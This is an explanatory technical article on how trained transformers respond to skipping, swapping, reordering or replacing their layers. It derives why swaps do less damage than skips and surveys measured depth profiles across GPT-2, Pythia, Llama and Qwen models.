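# Skipping, swapping and reordering the layers of trained transformers

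## Transformer layers and the ways of rearranging them

A transformer is a neural network that processes text, images or other data through a stack of similar units called layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Training sets the numerical weights inside each layer, and the trained model then runs its layers in the same order for every input. To test how much depends on that order, researchers remove or rearrange some layers of a frozen model, one whose weights are left unchanged after training, and measure how much the output changes. Models tolerate many such changes to their middle layers, but not to the first and last few.

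### From tokens to a prediction

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding, in a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. In a large model, each embedding is a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer in turn updates these vectors, and an output step turns the result into a probability for every possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the full computation for models that generate text, in which each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions.

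The running vector that the model keeps for each token is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. Let x(l) stand for the streams of all tokens as they enter layer l. Then

x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l))

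where f_l is the function that layer l computes. The added term is the layer's contribution, its output minus its input, which Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, use to measure how much each layer changes the stream. Writing the equation out for all L layers gives

x(L+1) = x(1) + f_1(x(1)) + f_2(x(2)) + … + f_L(x(L))

so the final vector is the embedding plus every layer's contribution. Since a sum comes out the same in any order, one might expect the order of the layers to be irrelevant. It is not, because each contribution depends on the stream at the moment the layer runs, and the stream at that moment already contains whatever the previous layers added.

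Each layer, or transformer block, has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for a given token, a set of attention heads assigns weights to the available positions, gathers information from their streams in those proportions, and adds it to the token's own stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. In most models the MLP receives the stream after attention has already added to it:

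a = Attention(Norm(x(l)))
m = MLP(Norm(x(l) + a))
x(l+1) = x(l) + a + m

The layer's contribution is therefore a + m. GPT-2 runs attention and the MLP in sequence, but Pythia, a family of open research models, runs them in parallel on the same input (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*).

The Norm step rescales a vector before attention or the MLP uses it. The standard version, layer normalization, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both versions keep the inputs to attention and the MLP at a similar scale even if the stream has grown or shrunk. They rescale only a copy of the stream, not the stream itself.

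The original transformer of 2017 and BERT, an early language model from Google, instead normalize after each addition, so a step computes Norm(x + f(x)). Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compared the two designs and found that normalizing before each part makes training more stable. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), that design is now standard. The difference matters for experiments on layer order. With normalization before each part, leaving out a layer removes only its contribution. In BERT, each layer also rescales everything that came before it, so the stream is not a plain sum.

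The one-stream equation does not describe every new model. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, DeepSeek V4-Pro keeps four parallel residual streams with learned mixing between them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) presents a model that replaces the plain sum with a weighted sum of earlier outputs, whose weights vary by token.

After the last layer, a standard model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

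### Why any layer can run in any position

A transformer layer turns a sequence of vectors into another of the same shape. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, note that the layers of a model share one architecture and differ only in position and weights. Llama2-7B, one of the models they study, has 32 layers with 202 million weights each. Because the shapes match, layer 20 can take the output of layer 5 as its input, and the program will run without an error.

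That does not guarantee sensible output. During training, layer 20 only ever received what layer 19 produced. Layers 5 and 19 can output vectors of the same shape without storing the same kind of information in the same way. If they stored it differently, layer 20 would turn layer 5's output into valid numbers with no useful meaning. Many of the experiments were designed with the hypothesis of a shared representation space in mind, which holds that different layers read and write information in the same format. As an aid to thinking rather than a theory, Sun and colleagues compare the layers to painters on an assembly line who each add a few strokes to a canvas or pass it along. If every painter can make sense of a half-finished canvas, removing one painter or changing their order need not ruin the picture.

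### Seven interventions on a six-layer model

The table gives one example of each intervention on a model that normally runs its layers in the order 1-2-3-4-5-6. Layers 2 to 5 count as the middle layers. A vertical bar separates layers that receive the same input.

| Intervention | Execution order | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Skip layer 3 | 1-2-4-5-6 | Layer 4 receives the output of layer 2 |
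| Swap layers 3 and 4 | 1-2-4-3-5-6 | Both layers still run once |
| Shuffle layers 2 to 5 | 1-4-2-5-3-6 | The middle layers run in a random order |
| Reverse layers 2 to 5 | 1-5-4-3-2-6 | The middle layers run back to front |
| Run layers 2 to 5 in parallel | 1-(2\|3\|4\|5)-6 | All four receive the output of layer 1 |
| Repeat layer 3 | 1-2-3-3-4-5-6 | Layer 3 runs twice, and every other layer once |
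| Replace layer 4 with layer 3 | 1-2-3-3-5-6 | Layer 3 runs twice, and layer 4 never runs |

Skipping layer 3 sets its contribution to zero, so some researchers call it zero ablation; others call it dropping or deletion. Layer 4 then receives the stream x(3) unchanged. In a swap of layers 3 and 4, layer 4 also receives x(3), but layer 3 then runs on x(3) + f_4(x(3)). Both layers still contribute to the stream, but each works from an input it did not have in training. For every swap of the form 1-2-4-3-5, Lad and colleagues also run 1-2-4-5 to see how much the displaced layer still adds from its new position.

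When four layers run in parallel, their contributions can all be added to the shared input, or their outputs can be averaged, as Sun and colleagues do. Each output equals the shared input plus one layer's contribution, so the average equals the input plus a quarter of the summed contributions. Averaging therefore changes the stream a quarter as much as adding does. Sun and colleagues also test a looped variant, in which the averaged result goes back through the same parallel group several times before it reaches the final layers.

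Repeating and replacing are easy to confuse, since in both cases one layer runs twice in a row. Repeating adds a copy of a layer and keeps all the original layers, so the model gets longer. Replacing puts the copy in another layer's position, so that layer is lost and the length stays the same. The effect of replacing can also depend on which layer is copied. In a six-layer model, copying layer 3 into position 4 gives 1-2-3-3-5-6, while copying layer 4 into position 3 gives 1-2-4-4-5-6, and these can damage the model by different amounts.

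The names for these operations vary between papers and sometimes conflict. Sun and colleagues' "middle repeat" is a replacement, because copies of the centre layer take the positions of all the other middle layers (1-3-3-3-3-6 in the example). Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, uses "interchange" only for a swap, but uses "swap-KL" as a general term that also covers replacement. Garcia warns that a pair of layers may pass one test and fail the other, because replacement tests whether one layer can do another's job, while a swap tests whether the order of two layers matters.

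"Layer swapping" also refers to a different experiment, exchanging layers between two models. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues, 2024), for example, replaces the first and last layers of a model tuned on mathematics with those of a model tuned on a language.

### Measuring the damage

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the altered model with the original. If the original assigns probability p(v) to each possible next token v, and the altered model assigns q(v), then

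KL = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Researchers average the result over many positions in a text. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it has no upper limit. Suppose that only two tokens are possible and that the original model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. An altered model that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a KL divergence of about 0.09 nats. One that reverses the preference, with 0.4 and 0.6, has about 0.33. Garcia treats values under 0.05 as negligible and values of 0.10 or more as a sign that two layers compute different functions, though these thresholds are a convention.

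Top-1 agreement is the share of tokens for which both models rank the same next token first. In the example above, only the first altered model agrees with the original. The measure is easy to interpret but coarse. It misses changes in confidence that don't change the top-ranked token, and it can count a tiny change as a disagreement when two tokens are almost tied. Lad and colleagues report it as "relative accuracy", alongside KL divergence, on a million tokens of text.

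Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the actual text. It is the exponential of the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10. Because perplexity doesn't compare the modified model with the original, an intervention can change many individual predictions but barely change perplexity if the gains and losses cancel out.

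Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a standard test. It is closest to what users care about, but a model that guesses at random on a four-option test still gets about 25%. Sun and colleagues therefore rescale each benchmark so that 0 is the score from guessing and 1 is the unaltered model's score. If guessing yields 25% and the full model reaches 65%, an altered model at 45% scores 0.5. Their tests for Llama2 cover science questions, common sense, ambiguous pronouns and grade-school mathematics, as well as a word-prediction task scored by perplexity.

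### The 2016 experiments on image networks

Researchers ran these experiments on image classifiers before they ran them on language models. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted and reordered parts of trained residual networks (ResNets), which use the same additive update as a transformer. Their main network had 110 layers in 54 modules. A module is the unit that adds to the stream, so it corresponds to a transformer layer. They trained the network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG-type network, which has no residual connections, and gave all its layers the same width so that they could remove any one of them.

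Deleting any single layer of the VGG network reduced its performance to chance, while deleting a single module of the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the few modules that reduce the image's resolution, and deleting one of those did modest damage. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, gave similar results.

Removing a layer affects VGG-type networks and ResNets differently because of their structure. A three-layer VGG-type network computes f_3(f_2(f_1(x))), so each layer's output replaces its input, and without f_2 the third layer receives a kind of input it was never trained on. In a ResNet, each module adds its output to its input, so the earlier stream still reaches the next module when one is removed.

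Veit and colleagues then deleted several modules at once. The error rose smoothly with the number removed. It was around 20% with 10 of the 54 modules gone, compared with 6.10% for the full network, and performance dropped severely with 20 gone. In a third experiment they swapped randomly chosen pairs of modules, excluding modules that change the resolution. They measured the disorder with Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that equals 1 for the original order and falls as more pairs are in the wrong order. The error again rose smoothly with the amount of reordering. Training with stochastic depth, which randomly drops modules, made the network only slightly more resistant to deletion, so the robustness did not depend on training with missing modules.

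Veit and colleagues treat a residual network as a collection of paths. Information can go through each module or around it, which makes 2^54 paths through 54 modules. Deleting one module removes half of them, and deleting ten leaves about one in a thousand. Long paths are more likely to be lost. If ten modules are deleted, the share of paths through d modules that survives is C(44, d) / C(54, d), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. That is about 34% for paths through 5 modules, 10% for paths through 10, and 0.04% for paths through 27, the average length. Veit and colleagues also found that almost all of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training, came from paths through 5 to 17 modules. On this account, the network survives deletion because many of the short paths that matter remain intact.

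The NIPS 2016 reviewers found the experiments more convincing than the explanation. One objected that the expansion into 2^n paths is exact only if the modules are linear, which they are not. Another complained that the paper never defined "ensemble" precisely enough to test the claim, and suggested a simpler reason for the robustness, which is that each module contributes little compared with the sum of all of them. That reviewer had confirmed this in experiments on deep residual networks.

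## Why changing the order costs less than removing a layer

Skipping a layer removes its whole contribution, while swapping two layers changes only their inputs. If every layer changes the residual stream only a little, a swap should therefore do much less damage than a skip. We can work out how much less by considering just two successive layers.

### The error of each intervention

Let f and g be the contributions of the first and second layer. The first layer turns the stream x into x + f(x). The second layer works on that result, so the pair outputs

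x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

The layers interact only in the last term, where g receives a stream that already contains f(x). A linear approximation separates this interaction from the rest:

g(x + f(x)) ≈ g(x) + J_g f(x)

Here J_g is the Jacobian of g, the matrix of rates at which each number in g's output changes with each number in its input. The product J_g f(x) therefore approximates how much the first layer changes the second layer's contribution. If we write f and g for f(x) and g(x), the original output is about x + f + g + J_g f.

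Skipping the first layer gives x + g, which loses f + J_g f. Running both layers in parallel and summing gives x + f + g, which loses only J_g f. Swapping them gives about x + g + f + J_f g, which loses J_g f but gains J_f g. Replacing the second layer with a copy of the first gives about x + 2f + J_f f. The main part of that error is g − f, the difference between the two layers' contributions.

Suppose, for example, that the stream holds only two numbers. Let f add 0.1 times the second to the first, and let g add 0.1 times the first to the second. Starting from x = (1, 1), the first layer produces (1.1, 1), and the second layer adds 0.11 to the second number to give (1.1, 1.11). The table shows how far each intervention moves the output from this result. Both functions are linear, so the error formulas are exact here.

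| Intervention | Error | Output | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run in parallel, summed | J_g f | (1.1, 1.1) | 0.010 |
| Swap | J_g f − J_f g | (1.11, 1.1) | 0.014 |
| Run in parallel, averaged | (f + g)/2 + J_g f | (1.05, 1.05) | 0.078 |
| Skip the first layer | f + J_g f | (1, 1.1) | 0.100 |
| Skip the second layer | g + J_g f | (1.1, 1) | 0.110 |
| Replace the second layer with the first | g − f + J_g f − J_f f | (1.2, 1) | 0.149 |

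The swap and summed-parallel errors are second-order, meaning that they contain only products of two small quantities. The second layer still adds nearly everything it would have added, and the error is only the small part of its contribution that depends on the other layer's small contribution. Skipping a layer causes a first-order error because its whole contribution is lost. Reducing both factors from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly halves the skip errors but cuts the swap and summed-parallel errors to a quarter.

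Replacement does worst in this example because it removes g and adds an unneeded second contribution from f. If the two layers were identical, replacing one with the other would change nothing, but skipping one would still remove a contribution.

The formulas also explain a result that Sun and colleagues found curious. When they ran the middle layers of Llama 2 7B in parallel and averaged the outputs, the model did better than when they skipped those layers but worse than when they reversed their order. Averaging leaves a large first-order error because it keeps only a fraction of the layers' summed contributions, while reversing the order keeps every contribution at full strength. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) added the contributions instead of averaging them. They found that running layers in parallel and shuffling them both raised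 perplexity less in Llama 2 7B than removing them did.

### Layers that commute

Two layers commute if running them in either order gives the same output. For small contributions, this requires J_g f and J_f g to be nearly equal, but neither has to be zero. Two identical layers commute, yet running them in parallel still loses J_f f. Layers can also run in parallel without loss and still not commute. If g adds 0.1 to the second number whatever its input, and f stays as before, running them in parallel loses nothing, but swapping them gives f a larger second number and shifts the output by 0.01.

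Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, proved the same formulas for the attention and MLP parts inside a single layer. They also tested whether the parallel term predicts damage in practice. They measured each layer's sensitivity, meaning how much the MLP's output changes if it receives the stream from before attention instead of after it. They then ran attention and the MLP in parallel in selected layers of frozen models. In GPT-2-large, this raised the loss by 0.02 when applied to 18 of the least sensitive layers and by 0.29 when applied to four of the most sensitive. In Mistral-7B, it raised the loss by 0.009 for eight insensitive layers and by 0.71 for four sensitive ones.

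Evidence that whole layers nearly commute goes back at least to BERT. In *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 12-layer BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then swapped its layers. The unaltered model was right 80% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Swapping two neighbouring layers lowered accuracy by about 2% on average. They also tried all 66 possible swaps of two layers, and accuracy generally fell more when the layers were farther apart.

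Zhao and colleagues traced this tolerance to the skip connections, which add the input of each part of a layer to its output. BERT would not train without skip connections, so they used small convolutional networks that recognise handwritten digits. In a plain network, swapping neighbouring layers reduced accuracy to chance. Adding layer normalization did not help, but adding skip connections almost eliminated the damage. This result fits the derivation, which depends on each layer adding to its input. It is also useful evidence because the derivation does not strictly cover BERT, which normalizes after each addition.

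Near-commutativity has limits even in BERT. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports that when all of BERT's layers were shuffled before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned models did little better on average than a randomly initialized network. Zhao and colleagues also found that the typical shuffled model fell to chance when three or fewer layers kept their places, although three more rounds of training recovered much of the loss. Their model had already learned the task before the shuffle, which may explain the better recovery. A full shuffle reverses the order of many pairs of layers, so small errors can add up, and it also moves the first and last layers.

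The small errors that swaps cause can even be enough to recover a lost order. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, solved a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which had taken apart a 48-block residual network (not a transformer) and shuffled the pieces. Park notes that swapping two such blocks causes an error proportional to the product of their contributions' sizes. After reassembling the blocks, Park sorted them by the size of their contributions, then went through the stack, swapping neighbours whenever that brought the output closer to the original network's. After 122 swaps, the outputs matched exactly and every block was back in its original position.

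### How normalization shrinks a small change

The normalized copy that a layer reads keeps the stream's direction but not its length, so an earlier layer's contribution matters to the next one only if it turns the stream. If the stream has length r and a small change w reaches it, the direction changes by about

(the part of w perpendicular to the stream) / r

*Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (2026) derives this expansion for a stream of length one. A perpendicular change of length 1 turns a stream of length 10 by about 6 degrees, but one of length 100 by only about 0.6 degrees. So the same contribution f has less effect on the next layer when the stream is long.

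The final output step also normalizes the stream, so an error's effect depends on its size relative to the stream's length. If f and g are each a tenth as long as the stream, skipping one causes a relative error of about a tenth. Swapping them causes a relative error of about a hundredth, unless the layers are unusually sensitive to changes in direction. The difference is even larger when measured by KL divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the change in the output scores.

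Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CQIL*, found this pattern in LLaMA models: the inputs of neighbouring layers become more alike with depth, and more so in larger models. They attribute this to the stream growing until each new contribution is negligible by comparison. They then measured the interaction term almost directly, by giving one layer of LLaMA-7B the input of an earlier layer and leaving every other contribution unchanged. If the input comes from the immediately preceding layer, this replaces g(x + f) with g(x), so the initial error is just J_g f. Perplexity stayed near its original value of about 6 for most middle layers, but the first and last layers were sensitive to the change. The last layers also have very similar inputs, so similar inputs are evidently not enough for a layer to withstand the change. Zou and colleagues point out that the last layers feed directly into the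 output.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models changed the computations of later layers much less than skipping one in the first half.

### Measured Jacobians

In an appendix, Garcia uses the same two formulas, J_g f − J_f g for a swap and f − g for a replacement, to explain why swaps do less damage than replacements. If the Jacobians shrink every vector they multiply, the swap error must be small compared with the contributions. Garcia tested that condition in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M, which both have 24 layers, by estimating each Jacobian's spectral norm on ten prompts. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a layer's contribution can magnify a small change in its input. The table gives the averages over prompts, with layers numbered from 0.

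| Layers | GPT-2 Medium | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 15.0 |
| 1–5 | 1.45–1.82 | 1.30–5.10 |
| 6–12 | 1.00–1.45 | 1.05–1.53 |
| 13–22 | 0.75–1.02 | 1.26–10.6 |
| 23 | 2.18 | 12.3 |

Only layer 20 of GPT-2 Medium met the condition, staying below 1 on all ten prompts, and no layer of Pythia-410M did. Small Jacobians therefore cannot be the whole reason that swaps have mild effects.

Garcia suggests that the two halves of the swap error can cancel. If neighbouring layers compute nearly the same function, then J_g f and J_f g are nearly equal, however large each one is. These products could also be nearly equal for layers that compute different functions, and such a pair would tolerate a swap but not a replacement. The cancellation is plausible but remains an inference, because Garcia measured only the norms of the Jacobians and not the two products.

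The spectral norm may also overstate the effect, because it describes the worst direction and the preceding layer's contribution may point elsewhere. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed full Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They compared the 64 directions in which each layer's output responds most strongly with the 64 input directions to which the next layer is most sensitive. The two sets overlapped about as much as random directions would. However, this comparison describes how a layer responds to small changes, which is not the same as what it normally adds to the residual stream.

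Their results also show how much a layer's own computation shapes its response to a change in its input. The Jacobian of a whole layer is the identity matrix, which passes the change straight through, plus the Jacobian of the layer's contribution. In Llama 3.1 8B, the norm of the contribution's Jacobian divided by the norm of the whole layer's Jacobian falls from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth. The contribution's derivatives therefore dominate in early layers and remain substantial in late ones.

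### When the approximation fails

The argument holds only when the layers' contributions are small. In the two-number example, replacing both factors of 0.1 with 1 makes the swap error 1.41, equal to the error from skipping the first layer.

It also requires derivatives that are small and change slowly. Attention can violate this because the softmax function that sets its weights is far from linear. Suppose a head gives two positions equal scores, so each gets half of its attention. If an earlier layer raises one score by 5, that position gets 99.3% of the attention. A linear estimate from the initial slope would give an impossible 175%.

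Some computations depend on a particular order. Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021, continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later reaches "Harry" again. A head in an earlier layer has marked the position of "Potter" with the information that "Harry" came before it. The induction head uses that mark to find "Potter" and predict it. If the two heads run in parallel or in the wrong order, the mark is not there when the induction head runs. This can make a large difference even if the mark is a small part of the stream, because the induction head depends on it.

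Neighbouring layers can also depend on each other in a way that makes reordering them more harmful than removing one. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one wrote. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution in the next layer's input, the next layer's output pointed more strongly against that contribution, which suggests that the next layer responds to it directly.

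They then found that, in many of the 50 directions that held the largest parts of a layer's contribution, the next layer's Jacobian had an eigenvalue near −1, so J_g f was about −f. Skipping the first layer would cause almost no error in such a direction, because the second layer would have erased the first layer's contribution anyway. Running the layers in parallel would leave that contribution in place. These 50 directions held only a little over 15% of the contribution's variance, so the effect does not necessarily determine the total error.

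In Garcia's own small models, a swap did not always do less damage than a replacement. In 12-layer models with about 64 million weights, swaps produced slightly more KL divergence than replacements on average. The Jacobian norms in most of their layers were between 247 and 370, far above those in the table. In 16-layer models with 152 million weights, the result depended on the distance between the two layers. For neighbouring layers, the median ratio of swap to replacement damage was 0.35 or 0.56, depending on how the model encoded token positions. For layers three positions apart, it was 1.16 or 1.24. A swap over that distance also changes the order of both layers relative to the two between them, so it adds several interaction errors.

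## Skipping one layer or swapping two neighbours

The simplest experiments change a model in one place at a time. A researcher skips one layer or swaps two neighbouring layers, measures the damage, then restores the model and repeats the test at the next position. Plotting the damage against position gives the model's depth profile. In most models, the damage is very high at the first layer and low through the middle, and in some it rises again at the end.

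### How the test works

Lad and colleagues ran this test on 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. The third version of their paper, from June 2025, covers four GPT-2, four Pythia and three Microsoft Phi models, and adds two Llama 3.2 and three Qwen 2.5 models.

They drew random sequences totalling one million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of documents. They skipped each layer in turn, each time running the altered model on this text and comparing its predictions with those of the original model. They then tested each pair of neighbouring layers in the same way, running layer l + 1 before layer l. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so it needs 48 runs for the skips and 47 for the swaps. Each type of intervention took about eight hours per model.

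Besides KL divergence and top-1 agreement, they recorded the loss and the entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. The 2025 version adds three benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), ARC-Easy (school science questions) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

Researchers can replace a skipped layer's contribution with its average over many texts, which is called mean ablation, instead of setting it to zero. Lad and colleagues chose zero to keep the skips consistent with the swaps, but this can make a skip look more damaging. If a layer adds nearly the same vector to every token, later layers may come to depend on that vector, and a skip removes it along with the rest of the layer's contribution. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) raise this possibility in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from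 Transformers with the Tuned Lens* when they discuss setting the contributions of later layers to zero. A swap largely preserves the vector because both layers still run, which may partly explain why skips and swaps do different amounts of damage.

### The depth profile

Skipping or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions of every model, regardless of size or family. The altered models spread their probability over a great many tokens rather than getting stuck on one, which indicates high uncertainty about the next token. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding, so the later layers cannot properly process a residual stream that has bypassed it.

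Changes to the middle layers did far less damage. The effect of swapping the last two layers varied between models. In some, it also made predictions very uncertain, while the GPT-2 models mostly kept their original predictions. Benchmark accuracy followed a similar pattern across all 16 models. It generally collapsed after a change to the first or last layer and held up after changes in between.

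Belrose and colleagues had already tested skipping on Pythia 6.9B, removing each of its 32 layers in turn and measuring the loss on text from the Pile. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other caused a "nearly imperceptible" increase in perplexity. But that description depends on the scale of the plot. A 0.1-nat increase in loss raises perplexity by about 10%, yet it is hard to see beside the increase from removing the first layer.

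Their result also differs from the general pattern in Lad and colleagues' benchmarks, because removing the last layer of Pythia 6.9B did little harm. The two groups used different measures, and a benchmark answer can change even if the average loss barely moves. The rise at the end is therefore less consistent than the one at the start and seems to depend on the model, the intervention and the measure.

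Sun and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on LAMBADA after skipping one layer or switching two neighbouring layers. They asked whether layer 6, which normally receives the output of layer 5, would fail if it received the output of layer 4 instead. The model was fairly robust to both changes except in the first and last few layers, and skipping an early layer was catastrophic. They took this as evidence that the middle layers share a representation space. The test measures how well the model predicts the actual word, so it also shows that the middle layers' tolerance is not specific to comparisons with the original model's output.

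### What "72–95%" covers

Lad and colleagues report that models retained 72–95% of their original top-1 prediction accuracy without fine-tuning, but they do not specify which layers this range covers. It cannot hold for every layer, because changing the first one was catastrophic in every model. The most natural reading is that it describes the middle layers. It could also be an average over all the layers of each model, since one complete failure among 24 layers would lower the average by only about four percentage points.

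The range is for predictions of single tokens, and disagreements can build up over a longer answer. If an altered model agrees with the original on 95% of tokens, and each disagreement is independent, the two models would write the same 20-token continuation only 36% of the time. With 72% agreement, they would do so about 0.1% of the time. A different token may still be right, but in a calculation or a computer program a single wrong token can spoil the result.

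This may help explain a much worse result in *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024), a paper on adding knowledge to language models. Deleting or inserting layers reduced accuracy to zero on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, so the researchers used multiple-choice questions to compare the layers. On those questions, removing shallow layers did the most harm to Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which agrees with the other depth profiles.

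### Why a swap does less harm than a skip

Lad and colleagues found that swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less damage than skipping one, as the linear approximation predicts for small contributions. They took this as a sign that some of the model's operations commute, but said this needed further experiments.

They also examined how moving a layer changes what it adds to the stream. For Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, they used cosine similarity to compare the outputs of attention and the MLP before and after a swap. Their self-similarity measure compares a moved layer's output with its own output in the normal position, while index similarity compares it with the output of the layer whose position it took.

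Self-similarity was generally high, so a moved layer adds to the residual stream in much the same direction as before, even though its input has changed. This directly supports the assumption behind the approximation, although cosine similarity does not measure changes in the output's length.

In roughly the first half of the models, when an MLP moved one position earlier, its output was even closer to that of the MLP it displaced than to its own normal output. In the second half, an MLP's output after a swap still resembled its normal output but was nearly orthogonal to its neighbour's. Swaps there are probably mild because each MLP keeps performing its own function from the new position, since the near-orthogonal outputs rule out the explanation that the two MLPs perform the same function.

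### Differences between GPT-2 and Pythia

GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B have almost the same number of parameters, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Pythia 1.4B has 24. Both showed the overall pattern above, with smoother changes from layer to layer in GPT-2. They differed most in the attention parts of the second half. In GPT-2, the outputs of these parts stayed similar after a swap and resembled those of their neighbours, which Lad and colleagues interpret as redundancy. In Pythia, the outputs of neighbouring attention parts became nearly orthogonal, and each one depended more on its position.

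Lad and colleagues propose two reasons. First, GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which sets random values inside the network to zero so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Second, GPT-2 XL divides its parameters among twice as many layers, so each layer has about half as many parameters and can make a smaller change to the stream. They compare this to taking smaller but more frequent steps when training a network.

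No controlled test directly supports either explanation, and Lad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the causes of differences between models. The case for dropout is weak. Dropout removes individual values rather than whole layers. Even when Veit and colleagues trained an image network with whole modules missing at random, it became only slightly more resistant to deletion. Dropout could still affect how language models respond to changes in layer order, but there is little reason to expect a large effect.

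There is somewhat more evidence that the number of layers matters. Garcia trained small models with 6, 12 and 24 layers for 10,000 steps and compared the damage from swapping two layers with the damage from replacing one with the other. The average ratio of swap damage to replacement damage was 1.37 with 6 layers, 1.01 with 12 and 0.60 with 24. However, the ratio could have fallen because swaps did less damage in deeper models or because replacements did more.

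Smaller layers also cannot explain every difference between families. Sun and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B tolerated their interventions less well than Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, especially changes to layer order. Yet Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B both have 32 layers and almost the same number of parameters, so the difference must come from something else about the models or their training.

Another possible cause is how the model encodes token positions. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each embedding, while Pythia uses rotary encoding, which rotates some of the vectors inside attention by an angle that depends on position. The choice made almost no difference overall in Garcia's two models with 152 million parameters, which differed only in this respect. The average ratio of swap to replacement damage was 1.24 with position vectors and 1.26 with rotary encoding. Garcia also switched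 off the rotation in Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, for 12 neighbouring pairs, and the ratio fell from 0.304 to 0.259. Swaps were still much milder than replacements, so the rotation evidently does not cause that difference.

### Single skips in newer models

Garcia also measured how skipping individual layers affects perplexity on Wikipedia text. The table gives examples, with layers numbered from 0. The tests for GPT-2 Medium used a different amount of text, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

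| Model | Layer skipped | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) | 5 | 5.1% |
| | 13 | 6.5% |
| | 15 | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 2 | 24.1% |
| | 3 | 20.2% |
| | 11 | 9.2% |
| | 25 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 1 | 23.0% |
| | 6 | 73.9% |
| | 7 | 9.6% |
| | 10 | 6.6% |
| | 17 | 2.5% |
| | 32 | 11.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B fits the usual pattern, in which skipping a layer near the start does more damage than skipping one farther in. Qwen3-8B is less regular: skipping layer 6 did three times as much damage as skipping layer 1, and nearly eight times as much as skipping layer 7. An important layer can therefore sit next to one the model can do without, and damage does not always decline smoothly from the early layers to the middle ones.

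A small rise in perplexity can also hide a larger loss on a particular task. When Garcia removed layer 17 from Qwen3-8B, the least damaging skip in the table, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 71.4% on HellaSwag and from 80.2% to 77.0% on ARC-Easy. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns, barely changed. But on LAMBADA, where the model must produce the exact last word, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 49.6%, so the model gave about a quarter fewer correct answers.

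In GPT-2 Medium, skipping layer 5 lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks from 48.0% to 46.4%, while skipping the first layer, layer 0, lowered it to 30.0%. On LAMBADA, the model's score fell from 49.0% to 44.5% without layer 5 and to zero without layer 0. Garcia used only 200 questions per benchmark, so differences of a few points on any one test could be chance, but the drop from skipping layer 0 is far too large to be chance.

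### Swap distances in newer models

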